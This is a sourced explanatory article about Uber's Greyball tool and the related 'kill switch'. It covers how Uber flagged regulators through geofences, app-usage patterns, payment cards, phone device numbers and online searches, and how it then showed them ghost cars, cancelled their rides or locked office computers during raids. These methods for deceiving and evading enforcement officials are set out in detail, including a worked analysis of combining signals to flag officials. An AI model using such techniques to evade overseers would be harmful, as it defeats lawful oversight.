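# Greyball: how Uber identified and evaded regulators and enforcement officials

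## Why were city inspectors trying to book Uber rides?

Uber, the ride-hailing company from San Francisco, used a software tool called Greyball to deny rides to certain people, including city inspectors and police officers who wanted to catch its drivers working without a licence. Once Uber tagged a suspected official's account, the app showed that person false information or refused the ride. The New York Times revealed the tool on 3 March 2017, and Uber soon admitted in writing that it had used Greyball in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014. The company had just started carrying passengers there without permits, and city inspectors were trying to prove it, mainly by trying to book rides through Uber's app.

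### UberX and the taxi rules

A passenger opens the app, sees nearby cars on a map and asks for a ride. The app passes the request to a driver, who can accept it and then cancel before the pickup. The passenger sees the driver's first name and the car's licence plate, and pays by card. American law usually calls a company that runs such an app a transportation network company, or TNC.

Uber also ran a black-car service, which caused little trouble in many cities because it followed the existing rules for limousines. UberX, by contrast, was a low-cost service that let nearly anyone with a decent car drive for Uber if they could pass a rudimentary background check, according to *Super Pumped*, a book by the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac. Its drivers used their own cars and held no commercial licence.

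Portland required much more than that. On the day Uber launched, the Portland Bureau of Transportation (PBOT), the city's taxi regulator, issued a statement that the Portland Mercury (2014) printed in full. Under the rules it described, taxi drivers needed a permit, which required an annual background check. The company needed its own permit, which required commercial insurance and inspected vehicles. Each car had to display a taxiplate, a numbered metal plate that identified it as a legal cab to customers and enforcement officers. The city's lawsuit, which the Portland Mercury (2014) quoted three days later, also cited requirements for a security camera and a fare meter.

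The rules also protected the companies already in the market. The Portland City Auditor's *Transportation Network Companies and Taxicabs* (2016) describes a system that capped the number of permits, regulated prices and let industry representatives take part in permit decisions. In July 2014 the city had six taxi companies, with some 400 to 500 vehicles between them. Sedan companies also had to charge 135 per cent of the taxi fare and make passengers wait an hour before pickup, according to the Institute for Justice's *Sedan Companies Vow to Appeal Federal Court's Dismissal of Their Lawsuit* (2014), which supported two firms suing the city.

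Uber asked Portland in 2013 to relax the sedan rules for its black cars, but accounts differ on why the request failed. Digital Trends reported that a committee made up entirely of transport-company owners and managers turned it down. A Portland Bureau of Transportation spokesman said in GoLocalPDX's *How The City of Portland Plans to Fight Uber* (2014) that Uber had asked for a meeting and then failed to turn up.

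Uber had a fair complaint about a closed market, but the city also had one about insurance, for which BikePortland (2014) gave the figures. A legal taxi carried at least $1 million of liability cover, as did an Uber car with a passenger aboard. Cover was lower while an Uber driver was on the way to a pickup. A personal policy typically does not cover business use, and Uber's fallback cover was limited to $50,000 per victim and $100,000 per collision. That was still twice the $25,000 per person that Oregon required of an ordinary motorist. Uber maintained that it was a digital platform connecting independent drivers with passengers, not a taxi service, and that it provided even this cover voluntarily.

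### Why the inspector needed the app

An inspector can spot a taxi by its taxi plate and walk up to it, but an UberX car had no such plate and looked like any other private car. Inspectors also couldn't phone for one, because Uber took requests only through its app or website. Brooke Steger, Uber's manager for the region, told BikePortland that the drivers did not wait in taxi zones or pick people up off the street. Portland later required this, and its current code allows ride-hailing drivers to take only passengers who book through the app.

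Booking a ride also gave inspectors the evidence they needed to issue fines. In GoLocalPDX's *Portland Sues Uber for Operating Illegally in City Limits* (2014), Bryan Hockaday, an adviser to transport commissioner Steve Novick, explained that a request on the app was enough documentation to fine both the company and the driver. The Portland Bureau of Transportation later made these stings, in which an official poses as a passenger, part of its routine inspections. Its *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) describes officers who book as customers, take a short ride, watch the driving, and then check the driver's papers and the car. Officers could also inspect cars in the airport waiting lot without using the app, but this was not an option in December 2014 because ride-hailing companies did not begin permitted service there until May 2015.

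The method was weak because the city could gather evidence only through accounts that Uber controlled, and Hockaday said that the app required a real name. Frank Dufay, who managed for-hire transport for the city, complained in Willamette Week's *Drivers, Wanted* that even a successful booking gave officials only a first name and a licence plate. By mid-December they had identified three drivers.

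### What a sting could cost a driver

Novick announced fines for drivers starting at $2,250 for a first offence, and a $1,500 fine for the company for each driver caught, according to Willamette Week's *Uber, Defying City Hall, Launches Its Service in Portland Today*. A 2012 city study cited by Digital Trends found that Portland's taxi drivers earned an average of $6.22 an hour, so the driver's fine equalled about 360 hours of a taxi driver's work. UberX drivers may have earned more, but $2,250 was probably still a large expense for most of them. The law also allowed jail, though BikePortland reported that a fine was more likely.

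Impoundment threatened drivers' income more directly, because the city would tow the car they used to earn it. Nevada had impounded nearly 50 cars that autumn before a judge's order stopped Uber there. Police in Los Angeles went further. LAist's *Uber Drivers Say They Were Screwed Over In LAPD Sting* describes how they arrested three drivers after a woman waved them down in the street and pleaded for a ride. The drivers called it entrapment. Police did not need the app for that sting, but it worked only on drivers willing to pick up a stranger who had not booked.

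Portland's threats were weaker than they sounded. A deputy city attorney, David Woboril, advised that towing the cars might violate the drivers' constitutional rights. In 2005 a federal appeals court had ruled against another Oregon city, Cornelius, for impounding the car of a woman who drove without a licence. Woboril took the ruling to mean that a city could tow a car only if the car itself endangered the public. In Uber's first ten days, Portland towed no cars and fined no drivers, but sent warning letters instead. Drivers did not know this in advance. One told the Digital Trends reporter that he had driven past first to see where his passenger was standing and with whom.

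Uber promised to cover any costs its drivers faced. Steger said publicly that the company would stand behind any driver who was fined or lost a car, and the same cautious driver said that Uber had been texting and emailing all day to say it would pay the fines and get cars out of impound. Uber needed to keep its drivers because it owned no UberX cars and depended on private individuals being willing to drive. Isaac writes that it advertised $500 in cash for a driver's first ride, and that Novick doubted he could stop the company but hoped to slow it down by scaring off its drivers. Uber's offer to pay the fines removed most of that deterrent.

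The fines were also small compared with what Uber stood to gain. Willamette Week's *Uber Has Been Hit With $67,750 In Fines* reported 16 penalties against the company in ten days, at a time when investors valued it at $40 billion. GeekWire reported that, in court papers, Uber put its losses from a ban in Portland and the cost of complying with the taxi rules at more than $100,000 each. But the city had raised the fine to $10,000. It fined Uber each time an officer successfully ordered a ride, so Uber avoided a fine whenever a booking failed.

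### From launch to legal service

On 12 November 2014 Uber began service in four Portland suburbs. Drivers there could drop passengers in the city but could not lawfully pick anyone up for the return trip. On 3 December more than 40 hoteliers, restaurant owners and developers wrote to the city council asking it to legalise the service. At 5 p.m. on Friday 5 December, Uber began operating in Portland itself without a permit.

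It is unclear how much warning the city had. According to Isaac, the Uber executive David Plouffe called Mayor Charlie Hales and Novick the day before the launch to announce it, and Novick shouted at him to get his company out of the city. Willamette Week reported at the time that Plouffe had called on Thursday but that the two men did not learn why until Friday. An aide to the mayor said that Uber had "completely, utterly blindsided" them.

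On Monday 8 December, PBOT's director, Leah Treat, sent Uber a cease-and-desist letter, and within hours the city sued in county court. The city asked the court to declare that Uber was subject to the taxi rules and was breaking them, and to order Uber to stop operating until it complied. Uber moved the case to federal court the next day, and the city asked that court for an immediate injunction.

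The city also tried to get the case sent back to state court. A federal court can hear a dispute between parties from different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and the city argued that profits from an illegal business should not count towards that sum. On 15 December, Judge Michael Simon rejected the argument in *City of Portland v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2014), because the case still had to decide whether the business was illegal. He set a hearing for 23 December.

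Uber agreed in a settlement to suspend its service while the city rewrote its rules, and it stopped at 11:59 p.m. on 21 December. The suspension was meant to last three months, according to *Uber drives out of Portland (for now)* (Lorenzetti, 2014), but lasted about four. A task force recommended a trial, the council approved it by three votes to two, and Uber received a permit for a pilot period that began on 24 April 2015. The pilot rules expressly forbade companies to block city officials from their apps. Nobody outside Uber published anything about Greyball until almost two years later, which suggests that the events of December had already led city officials to suspect Uber of blocking them.

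The council extended the pilot in August. In *Opening Doors, Connecting Portland*, Bennett (2015) claimed on Uber's behalf that the company had completed close to a million trips in the city by October. On 2 December the council adopted permanent rules, which took effect on 2 January 2016. They removed the cap on taxi permits and the price controls, and required ride-hailing drivers and companies to allow inspections on request. Thirteen months after its illegal launch, Uber had most of what it had wanted from the city in 2013.

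### The evening of 5 December 2014

The city's inspectors went out within minutes of the launch. The most precise account of what happened is a sworn statement that the city filed with its request for an injunction. The Portland Bureau of Transportation (PBOT) quotes it in a 2017 report. A PBOT "Regulatory Program Specialist", unnamed in the report, stood at the Arlene Schnitzer Concert Hall on SW Broadway between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. and hailed a driver through the app four times. "On all four occasions, after the ride was booked, the driver cancelled".

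The press account names an officer and gives different numbers. The Herald's *Uber launches in Portland without city OK*, which draws on reporting by The Oregonian, describes code enforcement officer Erich England trying to book a six-block ride outside a downtown hotel. Two drivers cancelled on him. He guessed that they preferred longer trips, tried again, and found no cars available. Hockaday and Dufay, also on SW Broadway, could not book at all. "I think they've blocked me and Frank," Hockaday said.

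The two accounts clearly describe the same operation, on the same street and the same evening, but they do not establish that the four cancelled rides in the sworn statement were England's. They also don't justify adding his two cancellations to the four to get six. There are reasons to think he swore the statement. The Portland Bureau of Transportation (PBOT) writes that it later featured in the New York Times article on Greyball, and the inspector in that article, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, is England, whose attempt someone had recorded on video. Isaac also places him in front of the concert hall. But the job titles differ, one source has a hotel where the other has a concert hall, and Novick had sent two code enforcement officers that evening, so the statement could be the colleague's. PBOT's press release of 8 December also reports two cancelled rides on the Friday, not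 four.

A cancelled ride does not prove that somebody has blocked the passenger. The Herald's report attributed the trouble to heavy demand, England blamed the short trip, and drivers that weekend were looking over their passengers before they stopped. Other people did get rides. A reporter for GoLocalPDX's *First Night in Portland* (2014) interviewed an Uber driver during a trip through downtown that same evening. According to PBOT's release, Uber drivers gave city enforcement officials three rides on the Saturday, so whatever was stopping the inspectors did not stop all of them every time. Willamette Week later wrote that Uber's evasion was obvious to the inspectors in 2014, but the public did not learn how Uber did it until March 2017.

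## How did Greyball identify officials, and what did it show them?

Most of what the public knows about how Greyball worked comes from four current and former Uber employees, who spoke anonymously to the New York Times and gave it documents. The Times published their account in March 2017, and its reporter, Mike Isaac, added to it in his book two years later. Uber's managers have since described in writing what the tool did to the app, but they have given little detail about how the company chose its targets. There is therefore better evidence about the false view of the app that officials saw than about the signals Uber used to identify them.

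### A different app for one rider

Everyone who opens Uber's app in the same place normally sees the same cars. Sullivan (2017), in *An update on “greyballing”*, wrote that Greyball hid this standard view of a city from individual riders and showed them another version. He was Uber's chief security officer, writing five days after the Times article, and most of the uses he listed had nothing to do with officials. Employees tested new features with the technology, and the company also used it to run marketing promotions, prevent fraud, protect drivers from physical harm and deter riders who broke the terms of service.

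Elvidge (2018), who ran Uber in Britain and Ireland, later gave a London court much the same account in *First Witness Statement of Thomas Elvidge*, written for the company's appeal against the loss of its London licence. He wrote that Uber had first developed Greyball to make legitimate changes to the app for certain users without affecting what everyone else saw. Software companies often need to do this, for example when staff try out a feature that customers shouldn't see yet. But Elvidge only joined Uber in September 2014, as a manager for Leeds and Newcastle, and Uber was using Greyball in Portland by that December. He probably learned this history from colleagues, and he was writing to help Uber save its licence.

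The Times's informants said that the tool grew partly out of safety measures in countries such as France, India and Kenya, where taxi drivers had attacked Uber's drivers. Uber scrambled the positions of UberX cars there so that competitors could not find them. Occupy SF's *Uber used Greyball fake app to evade police across Europe, leak reveals*, which reposts a Guardian article on the leaked documents known as the Uber Files, adds Rio de Janeiro to the list. Anyone who wanted to find an Uber driver could look at the map, or book a ride and wait for the car. Changing the app only for such people protected drivers while other customers booked as usual.

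These accounts are consistent if Uber first built a general way to change what one user saw in the app and then used it to hide drivers, though none of them dates either step. *Humans as a Service* (Prassl, 2018), a book on gig work, describes Greyball as a tool designed to defeat law enforcement, which would make officials its first target. But the book's notes cite the Times article, whose sources gave driver safety as an origin, so the book's wording is only weak evidence that Greyball targeted officials first.

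Greyball was part of a wider programme called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service", which Uber created to shut out people who, in its view, were using or targeting the service improperly. The programme began as early as 2014, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation, which took its description from the Times. The category was broad enough to include inspectors trying to fine Uber drivers as well as taxi drivers trying to attack them.

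Uber needed little new engineering to use the tool against officials, because inspectors used the app the same way attackers did. According to the Times, Uber's engineers noticed this as the company moved into new markets. The software also seems to have made no firm distinction between the two groups. When Sullivan announced a ban on using Greyball against local regulators, he warned that Uber would need time to configure its systems to enforce it. If each tag had reliably recorded its purpose, Uber could probably have found and removed the officials' tags at once.

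### The signals

When Uber entered a new city, its local general manager was responsible for spotting enforcement officers, the Times reported. One method was to draw a geofence around government offices. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that lets software treat the phones inside it differently. Staff then looked for people nearby who kept opening and closing the app, which Uber called eyeballing. Many people check for cars near a city hall, but someone who does so many times a day beside the transport department is more suspicious, particularly if they rarely take a ride. In its 2015 instructions for Brussels, Uber also told staff to check "eyeballs" and compare users' details with places such as police stations, according to Occupy SF.

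Eyeballing requires watching people over time, so it is a poor explanation for the first evening in Portland, when an inspector's bookings were failing within 45 minutes of the launch. If Greyball caused those failures, Uber had probably tagged the inspector before the launch. It could have watched people open the app in the weeks before, when it was already serving the suburbs, but it may also have started from names. If accounts carried real names, as a city official said the app required, an employee with a list of city staff could have found their accounts without a geofence.

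Uber also looked for payment cards linked to an institution such as a police credit union, a member-owned bank that mainly serves police officers. The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, so software could have checked every account this way, but the Times did not report how Uber did it. Such a card does not prove that its holder enforces taxi rules, because a credit union may accept officers' relatives as members and most police officers have nothing to do with taxi enforcement.

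Officials running a large sting sometimes bought dozens of phones and opened a new account on each, so Uber had no history of eyeballing to examine. Uber employees responded by visiting local electronics shops and looking up the device numbers of the cheapest phones on sale, which they expected a city department with a small budget to buy. It is unclear whether they recorded the numbers of individual phones or numbers that identified a model. Individual numbers would catch only people who bought from that shop's stock, while model numbers would flag every customer with a cheap phone, most of whom presumably bought it because they had little money.

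The Times counted at least a dozen signals in the VTOS programme but named only a few, and Uber has not published any formula for combining them. The informants described the signals as clues employees could use to judge whether an account belonged to an ordinary new rider or probably to an official, which sounds more like a checklist than an automatic score.

If the clues were inconclusive, employees manually searched social media and other information online, which could reveal the person's job when a phone or a location could not. In *Super Pumped*, Isaac writes that Uber's security staff looked deep into officials' digital lives and at times followed them to their houses. His 2017 article mentioned only the online searches.

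### Why one signal was not enough

Officials make up a tiny share of a city's riders, so even a good signal flags mostly the wrong people. Suppose a city has 100,000 Uber accounts, 50 of which belong to officials, and each signal flags 80 per cent of officials and 1 per cent of everyone else. A single signal would then flag 40 officials and about 1,000 other people. These figures are hypothetical because nobody outside Uber knows how accurate its signals were.

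A single signal then flags 40 of the 50 officials. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,950 accounts, or about 1,000 people, so only about 4 per cent of the roughly 1,040 flags are correct. The table shows the results when Uber tags an account only if several independent signals all flag it.

| Signals required | Officials flagged | Other riders flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
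| One | 40 | about 1,000 | about 4% |
| Two | 32 | about 10 | about 76% |
| Three | about 26 | about 0.1 | over 99% |

Before any signal fires, the odds that an account belongs to an official are 50 to 99,950, or about 1 to 2,000. A signal that fires for 80 per cent of officials and 1 per cent of others is 80 times as likely to fire for an official, so it multiplies the odds by 80. One signal raises the odds to about 1 to 25, a second to about 3 to 1, and a third to about 256 to 1.

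But each extra requirement lets more officials through. Requiring one signal misses 10 of the 50, requiring two misses 18, and requiring three misses 24 or 25. Those misses would be expensive in a place like Portland, where each successful booking by an officer could bring a fine. A wrong tag cost Uber only one customer's fares, so the company had a reason to accept some false tags rather than insist on near certainty.

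Manual searches offered a way to avoid the trade-off. If an employee needed five minutes to look up each flagged person, checking everyone flagged by one signal would take about 87 hours, while checking those flagged by two would take three and a half. It would make sense for Uber to narrow the list using signals that were easy to check and then have a person look at the remainder, and the Times describes the steps in that order.

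This calculation depends on the signals being independent, meaning that an ordinary rider who sets off one signal is no more likely than any other ordinary rider to set off the next, and that the same is true among officials. Two signals that measure nearly the same thing fail this condition. For example, a lawyer with an office beside city hall might open the app there every day and start most of her rides there. If Uber counted these habits as separate signals, it would be counting her workplace twice.

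If one in ten of the ordinary riders flagged by the first signal also set off the second, instead of one in a hundred, the two signals together would flag about 100 ordinary riders and 32 officials, and only 24 per cent of the tags would be correct. If half of the ordinary riders flagged by the first signal also set off the second, the share would fall to 6 per cent. If all of them did, along with every official flagged by the first signal, the share would be about 4 per cent, the same as with the first signal alone.

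Overlap among officials does less harm than overlap among ordinary riders. If the same 40 officials set off both signals, while the two signals remained independent for ordinary riders, Uber would catch 40 officials instead of 32 and the share of correct tags would rise to 80 per cent. Uber therefore needed signals that rarely both flagged the same ordinary rider.

Greyball's known signals probably all pointed wrongly to one large group, city employees with no enforcement role. A payroll clerk at city hall works inside the geofence, may bank with a municipal credit union and may carry a cheap work phone. More clues about government employment would not distinguish her from an inspector, but checking her online profile might. In Portland, at least 16 of the 17 accounts that Uber tagged belonged to government officials. Location and card data alone would be unlikely to produce that result,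 which suggests that somebody checked the list by hand or already knew the names.

### What the tag did

Isaac describes the tag as a snippet of code on the user's account, and according to his Times article it consisted of the word "Greyball" followed by a string of numbers. Employees seem to have applied it themselves. Elvidge told the court that in April 2017 Uber changed its systems to require employees to get approval from a manager and the legal department before applying a tag that altered the view of vehicles. This change would have made little sense if software had been doing all the tagging, but his statement doesn't rule out that Uber also applied some tags automatically.

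The tag was attached to the official's account, so it would have applied anywhere in the city. According to records that Uber gave the Portland Bureau of Transportation, the company left the tags in place throughout its suspension in Portland and removed them only when its legal service began.

Once Uber had tagged an account, the app could show its owner ghost cars, which moved on the map but did not represent real vehicles, or it could show that no cars were available. The published reports do not explain how the software generated the ghost cars' movements, or how Uber decided whether to show ghost cars or no cars at all.

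Refusing an official's bookings would not have been enough, because the map alone could help the police find cars. In 2015 Jo Bertram, who ran Uber in northern Europe, replied to a report that officers were stopping its drivers. In an email that Elvidge quotes in his statement, she wrote that if the officers were finding cars by looking at the app or by booking one, she would be "more aggressive on closing down the view and/or greyballing". The two measures probably match a distinction Elvidge draws elsewhere, between disrupting the app for all users and changing it for certain ones. Closing down the view would then have hidden the cars from every customer in an area, losing Uber their fares, while greyballing hid them only from the people Uber had tagged.

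Unlike a plain refusal, ghost cars could also hide the fact that Uber had identified an official. An official who reads that Uber has blocked him can open another account, but one who sees cars nearby may keep waiting. Erich England had at first blamed his short trip for not getting a ride.

Uber could also block people by location, without identifying anyone. According to the Guardian article on Occupy SF, a Danish employee sent Bertram a plan in January 2015 for "blackout geofences around main police stations". The article also describes a zone where people would see the fake view. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which led the reporting on the Uber Files with the Guardian, writes that such geofences made the app useless near police stations in Denmark. The email alone shows only that somebody proposed them. A blackout is much cruder than a tag, because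 it cuts off visitors and neighbours along with the police, and an officer can escape it by walking down the street.

Fortune (2017) describes a more automatic system than the Times did, in which Greyball let Uber ignore or cancel requests made near enforcement agencies or from accounts with payment cards that Uber believed belonged to government workers. A location or card could therefore have triggered the refusal directly, without an employee deciding to tag anyone. The Danish plan makes this plausible for locations, but there is no similar support for cards, and Fortune may only have been summarizing the longer process.

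The cancelled bookings are harder to explain than the false map. The Portland inspector swore that drivers had cancelled on him, but he could know only what his screen showed. Real drivers may have accepted the requests before Uber told them to cancel or withdrew the bookings itself. Or the app may have shown an acceptance and a cancellation by a driver who did not exist. Uber told the city that Greyball had affected 29 ride requests, which implies that it kept some record of them, but the city's report does not describe what happened between the request and the cancellation. This matters for judging the drivers, because they would have known about the evasion if Uber told them to cancel, but not if the app made up the acceptances and cancellations.

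Tagging an official did not reliably stop a booking. When a tagged official got into a car, Uber called the driver and told him to end the ride, the Times reported. An employee presumably made that call after noticing the trip, so at least some staff must have been following tagged accounts during rides. Isaac overstates the tool's power when he writes that England and his colleagues had no chance of ever catching the drivers, since Portland's officials got some rides that weekend.

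### The playbook

Uber's engineers wrote a playbook of these tactics and distributed it to general managers in more than a dozen countries, according to the Times. In 2017 Portland asked Uber for the playbook, which would answer many of the remaining questions, and for a copy of the software. Uber provided neither, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017). Dan Saltzman, the city commissioner preparing a subpoena, said the company "seemed to indicate" that no playbook existed, but he did not believe it. While Portland had only Uber's word, the Times's account has some weight because its sources supplied documents as well as their own recollections.

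On 17 March 2017 Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis and private hire operators, also wrote to Uber to ask how Greyball worked and what personal data it used. Uber replied a week later that it was investigating, and enclosed Sullivan's short announcement. Elvidge conceded in his statement that the reply "could have gone further".

Portland obtained records through its subpoena, but it signed a nondisclosure agreement with Uber and refused to release them in full. Willamette Week and Reuters appealed under public-records law. Monahan (2017) reports in *District Attorney Rod Underhill Rules Uber’s Greyball Technology and Playbook Are a Trade Secret* that Underhill, the county's district attorney, ruled for the city on 2 November 2017. He found that the records could show a competitor the technical mechanisms Uber used to run its operations, and that the company had made substantial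 legal efforts to keep them secret. The headline mentions a playbook, but the article describes only what the city had requested, so it does not establish that Uber ever produced one.

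## Where was Greyball used, and who at Uber knew?

Four current and former Uber employees described Greyball to the New York Times, including where Uber had used it and who knew about it. They spoke anonymously because the tool was confidential and they feared retaliation. The paper did not specify which of its claims came from their documents and which from memory, so readers cannot check most of the places it named. Better evidence became available in 2022, when journalists began quoting Uber's own emails, though the ones they quoted about Greyball came from Europe.

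### The list of places in 2017

The first online version of The New York Times' *How Uber Used Secret Greyball Tool to Deceive Authorities Worldwide* (2017) listed Boston, Las Vegas, Paris, Australia, China, Italy and South Korea as places where Uber used Greyball. When the Times retitled the article *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017), it removed Italy and lowered its count of the people at Uber who knew about the tool from "at least 50 to 60" to "at least 50". The Times didn't explain either change in the revised text, and KQED was still repeating the list with Italy the following week.

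The Times offered these places as examples, so Uber may have used Greyball in others too. Portland was the only place where the Times described a specific attempt to book a ride. The list doesn't show how many officials Uber tagged in places such as Boston or China, or for how long.

The Times reported that the playbook went to Uber managers on five continents. The places in the article lie on only four, so managers on at least one other continent had the instructions, though this doesn't show that they used them. Managers had a strong reason to tag inspectors where drivers were losing their cars, but little reason where the city already licensed Uber.

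Uber was still using Greyball in March 2017, mostly outside the United States, according to the same sources. The company told the Times that it mainly used the tool to hide drivers from competitors. Both statements could be true, so Uber's continued use of the tool does not prove that it was still deceiving officials then. A few days later, Sullivan warned that a ban would take time to enforce, which suggests that some officials' accounts were still tagged.

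### What the leaked emails added

In July 2022 the Guardian, ICIJ and their partners began publishing stories from the Uber Files, more than 124,000 internal documents dating from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016, had leaked them. According to its *Frequently asked questions about the Uber Files*, ICIJ does not plan to publish the whole collection, so everyone else depends on the passages journalists chose to quote.

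Devon Spurgeon, a spokeswoman for Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick, complained that ICIJ had refused to let her side review the documents, and said this raised concerns about their authenticity. But several people whose messages appeared in the stories responded with regret or defiance and did not deny writing them. Uber also acknowledged mistakes during those years. Forgery therefore seems unlikely, although short quotations could still read differently in a longer extract.

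By September 2014, an official in Munich had ridden with several Uber drivers, and the company expected those drivers to receive letters accusing them of carrying passengers without the necessary papers. "He drove with 4 other drivers before we were able to Greyball/ban," Cornelius Schmahl, an Uber operations manager, wrote in an email. The Washington Post quoted the email in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted.

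Schmahl's slash leaves it unclear whether Uber showed the man a false view of the app or simply closed his account, but he was describing something Uber had already done to a known official. The email also gives a clue to how Uber found him, since other drivers had already received such letters and staff could have looked for a passenger they had in common. That method needs no geofence or payment card and would rarely identify the wrong person, but it works only after the official has collected some evidence. When the Post asked Schmahl about the email, he replied with an image of a quotation about a duty to disobey unjust laws, which is sometimes wrongly credited to Thomas Jefferson.

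In October 2014 Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, then Uber's general manager for Western Europe, explained in an email why he preferred greyballing people to banning them. A greyballed user, he wrote, was "likely to think that there's just no supply out there", whereas a banned user would know that Uber had blocked him. The Post includes the email among discussions of how to avoid the authorities in Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. The email is strong evidence that a senior manager valued the deception itself, but weaker evidence that Uber used Greyball in any of those countries, because he was stating a preference and not reporting what staff had done.

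The files describe Brussels in much more detail. The authorities there hired companies to recruit "mystery shoppers", who would order Uber cars so that officials could impound them on arrival. Each impounded car cost €6,000, according to a 2015 Uber presentation of "war stories" that the Guardian described in the article Occupy SF reposted. In Portland, by comparison, the first fines for a driver and the company totaled $3,750.

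Uber received a tip about the Brussels operation in January 2015. According to the Post's article in the Sun Journal, Uber stopped newly registered users from ordering cars and used a geofence to screen requests in the area. When a request looked suspicious, staff were to advise drivers to circle around or claim to be stuck in traffic. Employees planned to watch the results on Heaven, an internal real-time display of trips across an area. Blocking new users stopped mystery shoppers with new accounts, but it also turned away all genuine new customers while it lasted.

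Accounts differ on whether Uber infiltrated the operation. The Post writes that the company had employees sign up as mystery shoppers to disrupt it. ICIJ writes only that Uber discussed having staff sign up under false names to learn about future stings, and Belga News Agency's *Uber files in Belgium* also describes a plan. The leak is therefore good evidence that Uber planned the infiltration, but weaker evidence that it carried it out.

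The Brussels plan alone does not prove that Uber used Greyball there, because none of its measures required a Greyball tag on an official's account. But the Post found repeated references to Greyball in connection with Belgium, Denmark and Germany, and ICIJ lists Belgium among the countries where Uber showed officials a fake app.

The Danish proposal for blackout zones around police stations would have reversed Greyball's usual method. According to ICIJ, nobody inside a zone could have used the app successfully unless an Uber employee had cleared them. Staff would have had to identify ordinary customers near a police station instead of picking out officers from a whole city's riders. The proposal came when Danish transport authorities were just starting to investigate Uber.

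ICIJ reports that Uber used the fake app in the Netherlands, Belgium, Russia, Bulgaria, Denmark, Spain and other countries it does not name. Its main article quotes no email about Russia or Bulgaria. Leiden University's *Bart Custers on BBC News about Uber’s Greyballing* (2022) is more cautious and refers to "indications" that Uber used such methods in several European countries.

### How strong is the evidence for each place?

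The table separates evidence that Uber used Greyball on officials from evidence that its managers merely discussed doing so.

| Place | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Portland | Uber's written admission | Admitted by Uber |
| Munich | Manager's email about an official whom Uber had greyballed or banned | Shown in documents |
| Belgium | Leaked plans for Brussels; journalists' summary of the files | Evasion shown in documents; fake app reported from them |
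| Denmark, Netherlands, Spain | Leaked proposals or discussions; journalists' summary of the files | Discussion shown in documents; use reported from them |
| Russia, Bulgaria | Journalists' summary, with no email quoted | Use reported from documents |
| Boston, Las Vegas, Paris, Australia, China, South Korea | Accounts by Uber employees in 2017 | Reported by unnamed sources |
| Italy | Leaked discussions; dropped from the 2017 list | Only suspected |

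The documents cover Europe more fully than other regions, partly because MacGann, who leaked them, was responsible for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It isn't surprising, then, that the published emails reveal little about China or South Korea, and this gap is not evidence against what the Times's informants said. Litigation in Australia later produced separate evidence.

It is less clear whether Uber used Greyball in Italy. The Times may have removed the claim because it was wrong, or because the paper could not confirm it to its own standard. It later emerged that Uber executives had discussed using Greyball in Italy, which makes the original claim more plausible but does not show that Uber tagged any inspectors there.

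The evidence with the clearest dates covers only the five months from September 2014 to January 2015: the Munich email, Gore-Coty's advice, the launch in Portland, and the plans for Denmark and Brussels. The following two years are much less well documented.

### The kill switch

Greyball could stop an inspector from proving that a driver had carried a passenger illegally. Uber had a separate tool, the "kill switch", for use in its own offices. During a raid, staff elsewhere cut the office's computers off from the company's servers so investigators could not read the emails and files stored there.

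Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber’s Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* (2018) described a May 2015 raid in which about ten tax investigators arrived at Uber's Montreal office with a warrant. Uber had trained its managers abroad to page a number that alerted specialist staff in San Francisco. Those staff then logged off every computer in the Montreal office. ICIJ reports that a Canadian judge later found that this bore "all the hallmarks of an attempt to obstruct justice".

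Uber confirmed on the day of Bloomberg's report that it had owned such a tool, known as Ripley. Its spokeswoman, Melanie Ensign, said the tool could lock computers and smartphones and change their passwords remotely, according to *Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US* (2018). She said Uber no longer used it.

Bloomberg dated its use from spring 2015, but the leaked emails show Uber cutting off computers earlier. During a raid in Paris in November 2014, Zac de Kievit, a lawyer for Uber in Europe, wrote "Please kill access now" and copied Kalanick and the general counsel, Salle Yoo. Staff cut off access within 13 minutes. In April 2015 Kalanick ordered staff to cut off the Amsterdam office's computers. De Kievit told colleagues that the Dutch authorities had arrested him there and accused him of obstructing justice. A Dutch prosecutor confirmed that the police had arrested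 an Uber employee that month, without naming the person, and said the parties had settled the case.

Companies commonly use similar software to protect lost or stolen laptops. Uber said that it shut down machines mainly to keep investigators from seeing more than they were entitled to, and former employees said that the company generally handed over specific documents when asked. Brendan Newitt, a Dutch lawyer, told the Post that a company may no longer legally make records inaccessible once a raid has begun and investigators have made clear that they want copies.

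ICIJ lists France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, India and Hungary as countries where Uber used the kill switch during raids. Uber also used it during a raid in Montreal, Canada. Its use in Belgium is doubtful for at least one raid, because Belga News Agency reports that staff were too late to activate it when a court searched the Brussels office in March 2015.

Some accounts treat Greyball and the kill switch as one tool. The Lever writes that Uber used Greyball to make company computers go dark during a raid, and that David Plouffe knew about the program. But the messages to and from Plouffe that ICIJ quotes are about the kill switch. During a raid in Paris in March 2015, he asked for "real time updates", and MacGann told him that staff had cut access to the company's IT tools. The exchange does not show that Plouffe knew about Greyball. Plouffe told the Post that some people at Uber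 had wanted to go too far and that he had objected when he could, sometimes without success.

The same confusion would distort the list of places where Greyball was used. Only the Netherlands and Belgium appear on both of ICIJ's lists, so merging the two would add India, Hungary and Romania without evidence.

### Who knew about Greyball?

The New York Times reported that at least 50 people knew about the tool and that some of them doubted whether it was ethical or legal. According to the paper, Ryan Graves, Uber's senior vice president of global operations and a board member, knew about Greyball, and the legal team under Yoo had approved it. Neither Graves nor Yoo responded to the paper's requests for comment.

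It is unclear which uses the lawyers approved. They could have approved the technology's more ordinary uses without knowing it was used on inspectors. The Times reported the approval in an article about deceiving the authorities, which suggests its sources meant that use. But the article quoted no legal memo and did not say what Yoo personally knew.

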